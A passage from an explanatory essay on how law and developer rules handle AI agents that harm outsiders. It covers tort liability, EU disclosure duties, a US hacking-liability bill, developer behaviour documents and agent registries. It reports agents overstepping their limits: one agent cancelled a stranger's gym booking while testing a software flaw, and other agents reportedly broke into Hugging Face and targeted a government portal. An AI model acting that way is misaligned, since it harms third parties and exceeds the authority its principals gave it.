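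Agency law does not add a general duty to get third parties' consent. A contract already needs the other side's agreement, even when two software agents make it. Outside contracts, ordinary tort law applies. If a broker takes somebody's bicycle on her client's instructions, both are liable unless the owner consented. The law thus already requires consent for things it recognises as entitlements. The first member on the gym's waiting list never dealt with Bird's agent, so disclosure rules wouldn't have helped, and a court might well decide that a free place in the queue is too minor to protect.

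An affected person may also be able to sue for negligence. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a company that deploys an agent can't excuse itself by saying nobody could have predicted exactly what the agent would do. They also cite a Canadian tribunal's 2024 rejection of Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Negligence law requires care beforehand, but the affected person can usually get a remedy only after the harm has happened, and only by proving a case.

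### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

European law gives some outsiders notice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. That summer, the EU postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems and gave providers of existing systems more time to comply with a separate duty to label AI-generated content, but it did not delay this one. A company that breaks the Act's transparency rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

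If Bird's agent had written to the first member in Germany to propose a swap, Article 50 would have entitled the member to know that software was writing. It would not have required the agent to say that it was acting for Bird, which the member would probably have cared about more. The article also gives nobody a right to refuse to deal with the agent or to ask for a person instead. Because it covers only direct interaction, it would not have required the real agent, which never contacted the member, to give any notice, even though the people an agent never contacts are often those who know least about its actions.

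American rules on artificial-voice calls are stricter. They require consent before an agent places a call, but they don't cover what the agent does next.

### Liability for hacking

A second American proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, has a confusingly similar name to Warner's. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had emerged that they had also targeted Australia's Medicare portal. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The federal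 and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

Hawley wants to apply the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" to AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Hawley's bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* discussed it on 9 November 2026. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

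The bill would not require any new consent or notice. It would add liability after the fact, which would give a reason to take precautions. The hacking law it builds on does contain a kind of consent rule, since entering a computer is lawful if its owner authorises it. But that consent comes from whoever controls the computer, which in the gym case would be the gym or its software supplier. The removed member could hardly use the existing law either, because a private claim like Amazon's requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

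The bill could also change who pays within the AI industry. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can settle whether the provider or its customer bears a loss, but someone who never signed it can still sue either of them. Governments have begun to use existing law too. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Courts have not yet ruled on that allegation.

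### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and revises it often; the comparison below uses the December 2025 edition. Both documents distinguish the model's principals from everyone else.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
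|---|---|---|
| Honesty towards outsiders | Claude should be honest and considerate to the other side in a negotiation, without representing its interests | The model should usually treat third parties with "honesty, kindness, and cooperativeness" while advancing its principals' interests |
| Harm to outsiders | A good professional avoids "harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf" | The model must not take illegal actions, whoever asks |
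| Side effects | Claude should be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause for human confirmation is most worthwhile | The model should keep side effects small, above all those its principals would not want or that are hard to reverse |
| Authority | Claude should stay within what its principals have asked and authorised | The model and its user should share an understanding of its "scope of autonomy", including when it must pause for approval |

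Neither document makes an affected party's consent a general condition of acting, though Anthropic's comes closer. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it is meant to consider whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it, along with factors such as how likely and severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. Consent can therefore change Claude's decision, but Claude may sometimes act without it. Anthropic also wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, which, like Scanlon's test, relies on imagined objections.

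OpenAI's rules on side effects mainly concern what the user or developer would accept. The user's approval might be enough to permit a side effect that affects a stranger, unless the law or another rule in the document forbids it. In both documents, as with existing confirmation prompts, the person who confirms a risky step is normally the principal or someone acting for the principal.

Even so, both sets of rules fit the gym case fairly well, since an agent that avoided harming outsiders and stayed within its authority would not have tested a flaw on a stranger's booking. Bird's agent cancelled the stranger's place even though it ran on a Claude model released after Anthropic published the constitution. These documents describe the behaviour developers want and help to shape training, but they can't guarantee that behaviour. They also don't give the removed member a right to complain to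 Anthropic. In some places, consumer law can hold a company to its public promises, but a person who never bought the product may struggle to enforce them.

### Admitting only registered agents

People affected by an agent's action need to know whose agent it was before they can complain. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to send it. In November 2026, they proposed a register that would link every agent to at least one identified person or organisation. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, software would check each action against them, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

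For a company like Amazon, this would replace an unexplained ban with a condition that any developer could meet. The gym would also have known at once that the cancellation came from Bird's agent, and could then have told the removed member.

Registration, however, governs only which agents an organisation admits, so only that organisation gets to consent. If the gym had admitted Bird's registered agent without fixing the flaw in its software, the agent could have cancelled the member's place just as easily. The member would have been protected beforehand only if the agent's legal terms had required the consent of whoever held a booking, and someone would have had to write that requirement.

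A register could also become another way to exclude people. A hobbyist who sets up an agent with OpenClaw may find registration much harder than Meta does. Fees, insurance or slow approval could leave the market to a few large developers. Criminals would presumably not register honestly, so websites would still need to detect unregistered agents that pass for human visitors.

Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they leave open how to test it in practice and what legislation it would need. Warner's proposed registry is narrower, since it would cover only agents that act for consumers on large platforms. The proposal would also limit those platforms' power to turn registered agents away. Without that limit, Amazon could require agents to register and still refuse them.
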